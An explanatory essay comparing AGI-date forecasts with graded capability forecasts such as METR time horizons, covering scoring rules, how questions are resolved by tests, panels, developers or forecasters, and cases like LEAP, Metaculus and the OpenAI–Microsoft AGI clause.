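# Graded capability forecasts and single AGI dates: which resolve more cleanly, score better and guide decisions better

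## What an AGI-date forecast and a graded forecast each ask

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed exact definition, but it loosely means an AI system that can do most or all of the mental work that people do. Researchers, investors and governments have long wanted to know when such a system will arrive, and the forecasts they get usually name a year. Other forecasts don't mention AGI. They are estimates of how far AI will have progressed by a given date on an ordered scale, such as a benchmark score, the length of task that a model can finish, or the share of a profession's work that it can do. Some forecasters and policy researchers think these estimates deserve much of the attention that now goes to AGI dates.

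An AGI-date question is about when some system will meet a fixed definition of AGI. A graded forecast estimates how far AI will have got on an ordered scale by a stated date. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, contains a good example of each. Its respondents are AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and "superforecasters", who are generalists with strong forecasting records. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey's April and May 2026 wave.

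For the AGI-date question, panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expect this to happen if it does. A system counts as AGI if it is commercially available, costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, and outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks "in every primarily non-physical occupation". For the graded question, panelists estimated the longest "80% time horizon" that any model will have achieved by the end of 2026. An 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with an 80% success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the measurements.

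Panelists answering the AGI-date question give the probability that AGI arrives before 2100 and the median year of arrival if it does. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. A panelist who gave both answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%. A headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" omits the condition that AGI arrives before 2100.

### Resolution, scores and calibration

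On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, many people post probabilities on the same question, and someone eventually resolves it by declaring the outcome. A carefully written question specifies in advance a resolution source (the publication or measurement that settles it) and often an adjudicator (the person, panel or company that rules on whether the criteria are met). METR's benchmark settles the LEAP horizon question, while the panel's own later opinion settles the LEAP question about AGI.

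After a question resolves, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. The Brier score, a common rule, penalizes forecasters by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who said 80% gets 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The rule is "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

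Calibration is measured over a forecaster's whole record. A forecaster who gave 70% to a hundred events is well calibrated at that level if about seventy of them happened. Judging this takes many resolved questions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that there are no resolved questions on the arrival of AGI. They also warn that good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to distant, vague ones.

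### The relation between the two questions

Suppose that capability runs along one ordered scale, and let $P(x, t)$ be the probability that AI has reached level $x$ by time $t$. Write $T(x)$ for the date on which some system first reaches $x$, and $X(t)$ for the highest level that any system has reached by $t$. Level $x$ has arrived by time $t$ exactly when the record at $t$ stands at $x$ or above, so

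$$P(x,t) = \Pr[T(x) \le t] = \Pr[X(t) \ge x].$$

Forecasters estimate $T(x)$ for a fixed $x$ when they answer a date question, and $X(t)$ for a fixed $t$ when they answer a graded one. Both estimates come from the same function, which rises with $t$ and falls with $x$.

LEAP happens to contain a matched pair. Besides the horizon question above, panelists estimated the year in which an AI model will achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert 8 hours or more. Here $x$ is 8 hours and $t$ is the unknown; in the other question $t$ is the end of 2026 and $x$ is the unknown. (Read to the letter, "8 hours or more" takes in longer tasks as well, which makes it a slightly harder target than a horizon of exactly 8 hours. The equation holds only if both wordings pick out the same $x$.)

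The numbers in this table are invented, to show how one forecaster's beliefs would answer both:

| 80% time horizon reached | By end of 2026 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 40% | 85% | 95% |
| 8 hours | 10% | 60% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 3% | 35% | 60% |

The row for 8 hours contains her answer to the date question, and the column for 2028 contains her answer to a graded one. The cell where they meet is 60%, so her median date for an 8-hour horizon falls before the end of 2028, and her median horizon for the end of 2028 is longer than 8 hours. She would contradict herself if she accepted one of these conclusions and rejected the other.

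The equation requires that $X(t)$ never fall and that the levels of the scale be ordered. The longest horizon achieved so far never falls, but the share of work that AI currently does can, because a firm can drop a tool that it has tried. For a scale like that, "has reached" must mean "has ever reached". The steps of the scale need not be equal. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This doesn't change any cell of a table like the one above, but it does change how bad a miss is. When a forecast is wrong by a factor of two, the error is larger in terms of difficulty above 30 minutes than just below it.

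The 8-hour question also asks for a date and is no vaguer than its counterpart, so asking for a date is not in itself a flaw in an AGI-date question. AGI-date questions usually differ from graded ones in other ways, most plainly in how far ahead the forecast reaches. When the LEAP survey opened, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, so 8 hours was between two and three doublings away, whereas the AGI question runs to the end of the century.

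AGI definitions also join many conditions. If a system must satisfy conditions 1 to $k$, then

$$T_{\text{AGI}} \ge \max(T_1, \dots, T_k),$$

because AGI cannot arrive before the last of its parts, and may arrive later still, since a single system has to satisfy all of them together. The probability of AGI by a given year can be no higher than that of the least likely condition. Under LEAP's definition one stubborn occupation could hold the date back for years while AI transformed all the others. Sarma and colleagues describe the resulting difficulty: a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the remaining 20%.

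The two kinds of forecast also tend to differ in how measurable they are, though they don't have to. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scores AI systems from 0% to 100% on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities, with AGI at 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. On that scale, an AGI date is a forecast of when a system will reach 100%, so the largest practical difference may be how many scores a forecast covers. A forecaster who gives dates for 60%, 80% and 100% shows readers her expected path to AGI, which they would have to guess from the 100% date alone.

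### Levels, horizons and shares

The best-known scale with named steps comes from Google DeepMind. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. The last principle is to define the path to AGI rather than a single endpoint. They modeled their scale on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. They grade performance (how well a system does a task, compared with people) separately from generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well).

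| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
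| 4, Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | None |

The placements date from 2023. A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, and it may perform at a higher level on some. The 2023 chatbots were already Competent at short essays and simple code but still Emerging at mathematics. Systems are compared only with adults who have the skill, so the percentile for English writing includes only people who are literate and fluent in English.

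The scale helps sort out what people mean by AGI. Morris and colleagues think that many existing definitions fit Level 2, while the definition in OpenAI's charter, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, fits Level 4 better. Two people who both forecast "AGI" may therefore mean levels that are two apart. LEAP's definition looks nearest to Level 3 because both use the 90th percentile, but it requires coverage of every non-physical occupation and adds a cost limit, which the levels lack.

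The scale is unfinished as a forecasting target. The paper proposes no benchmark and leaves open what fraction of tasks a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of AGI definitions, gives the scale only partial marks on two counts, because the link from percentiles to levels needs further specification and there is no established procedure for revisions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a different complaint from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the scale has only two grades of generality, narrow and general. Their own *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) has graded levels of generality instead. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the DeepMind levels with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match, and finds that existing benchmarks neither cover that range nor compare systems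 robustly with people. Levels also don't translate between companies. Fortune (2024) noted that OpenAI's five-tier scale includes AI that does the work of an organisation, a level with no counterpart in DeepMind's scale.

Time horizons replace the named rungs with a continuous quantity. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out METR's method. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and timed skilled people on most of them. A one-minute task might be to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia; a task of 56 minutes, to write a script that converts data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples; a task of eight hours, to make a program for testing trading strategies run some 30 times faster. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times. For each agent, METR fits a curve to its successes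 and failures:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln m)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $m$ is the human time for the task and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When $m = h$ the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The curve reaches 80% where $\beta(\ln h - \ln m) = \ln 4$, which gives

$$h_{80} = h \, e^{-\ln 4/\beta}.$$

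Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a $\beta$ between about 0.8 and 1. A forecasting question that leaves out the success rate is therefore ambiguous by a factor of about five. METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, uses the same definitions for newer systems. Horizons measure how long a task takes a human, so a model with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

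A task share is the fraction of a defined body of work that AI does or could do. One example is the fraction of the cognitive tasks of 2020 that AI could automate. The definition specifies a year because jobs change as people hand parts of them to machines, so the set of "today's tasks" would keep changing. Another example is the share of AI research that AI systems carry out. RAND researchers suggest that planners should rethink their plans when that share reaches 50%.

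What AI could do can differ greatly from what it actually does. Morris and colleagues want AGI defined by what a system is capable of, whether or not it is deployed, since law, custom and safety concerns can all delay deployment. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap comes from the different framing of the two questions, but a question about AI's share of tasks invites the same confusion if it doesn't specify whether it means tasks AI does or tasks it could do.

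### The case for asking about more than AGI

In *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, Zach Stein-Perlman, a co-author of surveys of AI researchers, considers which milestone to forecast and admits that "it's messy and I don't have answers." AGI, he writes, is vague, and it stresses generality when people care about capability. High-level machine intelligence is better defined but will come after the developments that deserve attention. "Transformative AI", meaning AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, leaves unclear which year a forecaster should name. If the AI of 2025 would take ten years to bring on such a transition with no further progress, and the AI of 2026 would take one, the 2026 systems would set off the transition even though the 2025 systems were already capable of it.

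He quotes two colleagues on what to ask instead. Michael Aird suggested that for some purposes it may help more to know when AI will reach various earlier capability levels, "in what order, or how far apart from each other". Ashwin Acharya wanted forecasters to think about the details of the capabilities that will emerge and how those details affect what people can usefully do. Aird's proposal still consists of date questions, but they cover more capability levels.

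Some of the problems Stein-Perlman lists would affect forecasts on any scale. Respondents need to know whether to assume that no catastrophe comes first, and whether the question is about when something happens or when it becomes feasible. A reader commented beneath the post that the problem might be insurmountable, because nobody knows exactly what the future AI with the worrying properties will be like. That objection also bears on graded questions, since whoever picks a scale has to guess which capabilities will matter.

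Sarma and colleagues, writing from a policy perspective, similarly recommend stating exactly what a forecast is about and tracking several dimensions of capability instead of one threshold. Their main reason is that AI's abilities are uneven. A system can write expert code and fail at elementary physical reasoning, and dangerous skills in hacking or biology may come before AGI under any definition. They still think AGI is a meaningful concept, because defining it as doing every task at expert level remains coherent however unevenly the abilities arrive. Language models drafted most of the report's prose, and the researchers checked it. The report synthesizes other people's work, so it adds an argument but no new test of whether the advice works.

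Stein-Perlman's criteria for a good target correspond to three separate claims that people could make for graded forecasts. He wants targets to be concrete and depend only on the AI itself, which would help them resolve cleanly. He wants them to be easy to forecast, which should improve scores. He also wants them to track something people care about, because otherwise they are unlikely to improve decisions. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, the top score on an old multiple-choice exam may resolve precisely, and forecasters may predict it almost perfectly, but it won't help a health ministry decide whether to prepare for AI-assisted bioweapons.

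## Who decides that AGI or a capability level has been reached

Nobody can score a forecast until someone rules on the outcome. People will probably dispute that ruling for AGI, since half the field may accept a system as AGI while the other half doesn't. Writers of AGI questions have dealt with this by listing tests, naming a judge or convening a panel. Forecasts of capability levels also need a judge, which is sometimes the company that built the system.

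### Metaculus's four criteria

About 1,800 people have forecast on Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a Metaculus question that opened in January 2020 and could stay open until 2200. An older version of its text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, used the plain term AGI. The author wanted a definition tied to established benchmarks, and accepted that this arguably set a lower bar. A single system must be able to do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

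- It reliably passes a Turing test (a conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person) of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which the test-taker needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of an SAT, the American college admissions exam, from about 2015 to 2020. It has to work from images of the pages, and its training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams.
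- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after less than the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be "unified", which rules out a combination of four specialist programs. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game.

The question resolves with either a demonstration or a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system could meet the criteria. If people dispute a claim, the question's author and two AI experts, whom the author chooses "in good faith", decide by majority vote. The official date is the day somebody first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the vote comes much later.

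The question was still open in October 2026. Metaculus showed a median date of 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. So a quarter of the probability lay on dates that had already passed. The backdating rule makes this less strange than it looks, because a forecaster may believe that some existing system already qualifies and that the ruling will come later. (Old forecasts that people never updated may explain some of it too.)

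A system meets a definition like this only when it has passed every test, and the last one it passes may have little to do with general intelligence. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, claimed AI had already passed three of the four tests. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But the question requires a single model to pass every test, and Mollick cited three different models. A newer model could presumably pass all three tests, but outsiders would struggle to verify the SAT condition because AI companies rarely disclose which exams their training data contains.

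Montezuma's Revenge is hard for learning programs because a player has to do many things right before earning any points. When Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017) closed to new forecasts in August 2018, forecasters expected a solution soon, with an estimate of June 2019. The companies that train today's general models have little to gain from the game, so it may be the last unpassed test mainly because few people are trying to pass it. In that case, the date of "weakly general AI" depends partly on when somebody decides to run the experiment.

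*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the hard part is the Turing test rather than the game, because it is the only one of the four with an adversary. A human judge can ask a commercial chatbot how to make a chemical weapon, and its polite refusal reveals that it is a machine, however intelligent it is. Passing would require a developer to build a system meant to impersonate people, which is a different goal from building a capable one. Some forecasters define AGI by such a test alone. Manifold's *AGI When?*, a prediction market, resolves to the year in which a system exists that can pass a "high quality, adversarial" Turing test. It leaves the exact test open, referring traders to two outside sources for proposed testing criteria.

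Another problem with the Loebner criterion is that it refers to a contest that no longer exists. The Loebner Prize was an annual Turing-test contest whose silver medal was reserved for a program that judges couldn't distinguish from a person in a text conversation. In September 2021 a Metaculus user asked when the first silver medal would be awarded, in Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021). Five people answered, with a median of July 2031. The question was due to stay open until March 2025, but Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous" on 27 October 2021, probably because the contest had last been held in 2019. The AGI question could stay open because it requires a test "of the type" that would win the medal, but someone must then decide what the contest would have demanded. A larger question on the same test, Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed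 by 2026?*, had 791 forecasters and a community prediction of 60%. In December 2024 it was closed to forecasts but still unresolved.

Other forecasts depend on the AGI ruling. Metaculus's list includes eleven questions that begin "Five years after AGI", on matters from inequality to human extinction, and the five-year period can't start until somebody decides that AGI has arrived.

### People and panels as judges of AGI

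A question writer can rely on people's judgment instead of tests, but needs to choose those people carefully. The Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to resolve "yes" if industry experts agreed that a system had met Metaculus's milestone. One potential trader refused to bet, saying that industry experts are biased.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters in 2022, left the decision to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament's question 51 is whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts at 9%. The question is easy to settle, and hardly anyone will dispute the result if Bostrom gives a clear answer.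 But the 9% depends both on how likely experts think AGI is and on how likely they think Bostrom is to acknowledge it. The same 9% could come from an expert who gives AGI a 12% chance and thinks Bostrom would acknowledge it three times in four, or from one who gives AGI a 9% chance and is certain that he would.

LEAP leaves the decision to a majority of its panel instead of one man, which makes it less exposed to one person's idiosyncrasies. More than half of the panelists have to agree that a system beats the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a limited cost. The reference to 2025 stops the standard from rising as professionals get better with AI's help.

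The panelists could still apply different definitions when they vote. In a footnote to the same results, the Forecasting Research Institute describes AGI as a commercial system that beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Beating the best human is much harder than beating the 90th percentile, but covering the vast majority of tasks is easier than covering 90% of the tasks in every occupation. Since two versions of the definition can appear in one article, several hundred people are unlikely to all keep the same one in mind for decades. It is also unclear who would vote, because LEAP is a three-year survey and its experts' median year for AGI is 2050. Someone would probably have to assemble a new panel to give the verdict that the old one was forecasting.

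The stakes of such a ruling were especially high in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. For years, its terms were that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how this clause developed. The companies needed a firmer definition of AGI than the one in OpenAI's charter. Under a 2023 agreement, later reported by The Information, AGI would be achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is more precise than the charter's "most economically valuable work", but whether a system is able to generate profits it hasn't yet generated is still a matter of opinion.

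In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's exclusive rights were to last until AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, although Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI slightly reduced this conflict. The panel was a sensible check on a premature claim. Under the published terms, however, it would act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it offered no protection if OpenAI reached AGI and chose not to declare it.

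That arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI mentioned neither AGI nor the panel. Willison infers that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) also states that no panel remains and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI. They are probably right, because the main terms that used to depend on AGI now end on fixed dates or have been removed. The companies had other reasons to renegotiate, so the amendment does not establish that they found AGI unworkable as a trigger. The Decoder cites a report that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through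 Amazon's cloud.

When no contract or panel decides, anyone can declare AGI. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people may look back and date AGI to about now. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as saying, "I think it might be about this model". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI left that claim out of its launch materials. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived" and that 400,000 more GPUs were about to come online. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, written by an engineer, observes that Huang tends to declare victory just when his company needs the market to believe it.

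Neither statement would settle the Metaculus question. Brockman was talking about AGI in general, not the four criteria, and Huang didn't develop the model. A forecaster can instead ask about the declaration itself. Metaculus did this with "Will OpenAI claim GPT-5 is AGI within 30 days after its release?", which resolved cleanly as "No". Such questions are easy to resolve because they are about a company's public relations.

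### Levels that a developer assigns to itself

Whether a capability level is easier to judge than AGI depends in practice on who assigns it, even though the level covers less ground. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI itself decides which risk level a model has reached in areas such as cybersecurity. In September 2026 it declared Astra its first model at the "Critical" level. According to Business Standard, a model at this level can find unknown vulnerabilities and build working attacks against well-defended systems largely by itself.

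Some of the evidence is concrete. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of skill at building such attacks, and OpenAI reports that during testing Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's browser. But OpenAI has to judge what counts as "well-defended" and "largely by itself", and outsiders can't see most of the evidence it uses. The forecast "OpenAI will declare a Critical model by the end of 2026" can therefore be resolved without argument, while resolving a forecast that some AI system will have the underlying ability requires trusting OpenAI's reading of its own tests. Those tests also provide no information about companies that don't use the scale.

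Developers have reasons both to delay and to make a declaration that a model has reached a high capability level. Declaring it brings restrictions on who may use the model, but also presents the model to customers and investors as extraordinarily powerful. These opposing motives make it hard to tell which way a developer is biased, so an outsider can't correct for the bias.

The developer also controls the scale. In April 2025 OpenAI deleted persuasion from the categories that its framework tracks, while forecasts about the level its models would reach in that category were still open. The organiser of such a forecast can resolve it at the last level OpenAI published, which penalises people who expected a rise that OpenAI had stopped looking for, or void the question, which discards the forecasts. Voiding would do little harm if questions were voided at random, but a company might be more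 inclined to drop a category in which its models are improving quickly. That may not be why OpenAI dropped persuasion, but forecasters can't rule it out.

The Loebner question failed in much the same way, because an institution withdrew what forecasters were waiting for. A question writer can guard against this by specifying the version of the scale ("as OpenAI defined it in December 2023") and naming a second judge. This works better for a public contest than for a company's internal levels, since the second judge would still need access to the company's model and test results.

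### Forecasting what a panel will say

LEAP uses levels that no company controls. Its first wave, in 2025, described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In "slow progress", AI can do roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours and can make a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. In "rapid progress", AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. "Moderate progress" lies in between. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

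The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panelists what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of AI progress (question reproduced in Yarrow Bouchard, 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*). The average expert answered 23% for "rapid". The institute's report and its announcement presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although panelists were not asked how likely each scenario was.

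Bouchard objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that share. Likewise, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that she has a 55% chance of winning. The forum writer titotal, whom Bouchard credits with persuading the institute, then worked through the consequences with an example.

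Suppose that a panelist believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She also thinks that the panel is fallible and a little excitable. If progress really is rapid, she gives a 90% chance that the panel's verdict will be "rapid", and if it isn't, a 20% chance that the panel will say so anyway. With $r$ for her belief and $q$ for the probability of a "rapid" verdict,

$$q = 0.9\,r + 0.2\,(1-r) = 0.207 + 0.154 \approx 0.36.$$

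She gives a "rapid" verdict a 36% probability but rapid progress itself only 23%. Almost half of the 36% comes from cases where the panel wrongly declares progress rapid. There would be a gap even if the panel weren't biased towards "rapid". If it erred 10% of the time in both directions, she would give a "rapid" verdict a 28% probability, because symmetric errors pull any probability towards a half.

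A reader of the survey has to go the other way, from the answer to the belief. On the same assumptions about the panel,

$$r = \frac{q - 0.2}{0.7},$$

so a panelist who gives a 23% probability of a "rapid" verdict would believe in rapid progress at about 4%. The reader doesn't know what each panelist assumes about the others, and so can't undo the calculation.

LEAP actually asked for the share of votes, which is one step further removed than the probability of a verdict. Suppose our panelist expects 90% of the votes to go to "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% if it isn't. The share will then be 90% with a probability of 0.23 and 20% with a probability of 0.77. Her best answer is the average, 36%, if the institute penalises the square of her error, but the median, 20%, if it penalises the size of the error itself. LEAP uses the square, but few people will work this out during a long survey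 whose scenario question alone is more than three pages long. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted that he had misread the question.

The institute's original reading would have been correct for some questions. Bouchard gave the example of asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted between now and then. Bouchard argued that because the share will be close to 0% or 100%, a person who thinks an eruption 51% likely should answer 100%, which hides her probability. That is true if the scorer penalises the absolute error, but under the squared penalty her best answer is 51%, the same as her probability. So an expected share can stand in for a probability when the panel will be nearly unanimous and right. A panel that has to classify AI progress is unlikely to be nearly unanimous, and also unlikely to be right.

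In the same year, people read the same few paragraphs describing the slow scenario and disagreed about how close current AI was to it. Bouchard described the scenario as "either nearly AGI or AGI outright" and complained that panelists had no option for less progress than that. One of the report's authors replied that some people held the opposite view, that AI had already achieved the slow scenario in 2025.

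The institute defended the question by saying it wanted one it could score. In 2030 people may well disagree about whether progress was moderate or rapid, and researchers will have nowhere to look up the answer, but they can count the panel's votes and reward the people who predicted them. Forecasters call this intersubjective resolution. The report's author noted that a panel's collective judgement is usually better than one person's, that the great majority of LEAP's questions resolve in the ordinary way, and that some people at the institute find the scenario questions much less compelling than the others. I think this justifies asking the question, but not reporting the answers as probabilities of rapid progress. The institute seems to have accepted that, since by 2 December 2025 its report said that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

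A better survey could ask panelists for both their own probability of rapid progress and the probability that "rapid" will win the panel's vote. The institute can score only the second answer, and nobody can score the first. The gap between the two would show how far each panelist trusts the panel. LEAP's question about AGI already asks for the probability of a majority verdict, so it avoids the confusion about shares, but the answers still reflect panelists' beliefs about one another's errors.

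### A forecaster who scores herself

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, reviewed her own forecasts instead of using a panel or a company. In January 2026 she described ten tasks in ordinary language, two in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task in each pair by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. In August she reviewed them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), and delegated much of the work to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

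| Area | Easier task (80%) | August 2026 | Harder task (20%) | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon, or a similar game, as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Not met |
| Video | Make a somewhat coherent 4-minute video from one paragraph | Close | Make a 10-minute film that resembles a festival entry | Not met |
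| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that sell | Probably met | Make a text game or visual novel to match or beat a named favourite | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous |

The Olympiad forecast was the easiest to judge because an outside body sets the problems and marks the answers. Several AI systems scored 42 out of 42 in July. The forecast about the mathematics paper was the hardest to judge. In the previous months, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and Cotra at first thought her forecast had clearly been beaten. When she wrote this on X, several people replied that the agents couldn't yet explain their research well enough to write the paper on their own. She now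 calls the forecast ambiguous, but "beaten in spirit", because in January she was mostly thinking about the mathematics.

That is probably an honest account of what she meant, but no one else can check it. Her Brier penalty for this 20% forecast is sixteen times larger (0.64 against 0.04) if "write a paper" refers only to the mathematics. The dispute also shows how standards can shift without anyone acting in bad faith. It hardly mattered whether the forecast was about proofs or prose until AI could do the proofs, and then attention moved to the prose.

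The two models disagreed about the birthday party. Fable judged that an AI had probably organised one already, though nobody had published the fact, while Sol judged that it hadn't happened yet. Fable also counted the 4-minute video as done at first, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, the models could find only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Her own judgement was closer to the stricter view in both cases. The party is hard to judge because an AI might manage it if someone took more trouble and spent more money than a child's party is worth. Two judges with the same evidence will therefore disagree if one rules on what an AI has done and the other on what an AI could do.

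AI models are quick, cheap judges and can search far more widely than a volunteer would, but they may not be neutral. Part of the evidence for the Pokémon verdict was that Fable itself had finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. The exercise is also hard to repeat, because a payment problem meant Sol ran on a weaker setting for part of the conversation. Cotra overruled the models where she disagreed, which kept the scoring sensible but also made her the final judge of her own record.

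### The costs of each judge

| Judge | Bias | Delay | Drift of the standard | Stake in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of tests, with a vote on disputes | The author picks the other two voters | Until one system has taken every test | Small for the SAT, larger for the Turing test | Low, except for a developer who claims success |
| One named person | His own idea of AGI | Short, if he is willing to speak | Large, as nothing fixes his idea | His reputation |
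| Majority of a panel | Who joins and who stays | Until the next vote | Moderate, if the text fixes a reference year | The panelists' own scores |
| Developer alone | Commercial, in either direction | Usually short | Large, as the developer can rewrite the scale | Very high |
| Developer, with a panel to verify | As above, less false alarms | Until the developer makes a claim | Small, if a contract fixes the definition | Very high for the developer |
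| The forecaster | Her memory of what she meant | Short | Moderate | Her own record |

The panel also has a stake in the result, though it is easy to miss. LEAP's panelists forecast the vote and then vote themselves, so a panelist who predicted that most people would choose "slow" has a small reason to choose it herself. With hundreds of voters, any one panelist's effect on the result is negligible, but it would be larger in a group of three.

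Some forecasters have proposed a standing "resolution council" of technically expert volunteers who would rule on AI questions for any forecasting project that asks. Its members would not be the people making the forecasts, and its past verdicts would be public, so forecasters could learn how it interprets vague terms. Its most useful power would be to rule on whether something was possible even if nobody had tried it. In the proposal's example, someone predicts in 2000 that by 2020 a program will have reached superhuman skill at the board game Othello purely by playing against itself. If no one builds the program, the forecast counts as wrong, even though the technology of 2020 could very likely have done it. A council could decide whether a competent team would have succeeded. It could do the same for Montezuma's Revenge, so that the date of "weakly general AI" would no longer depend on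 whether anyone chose to attempt the game.

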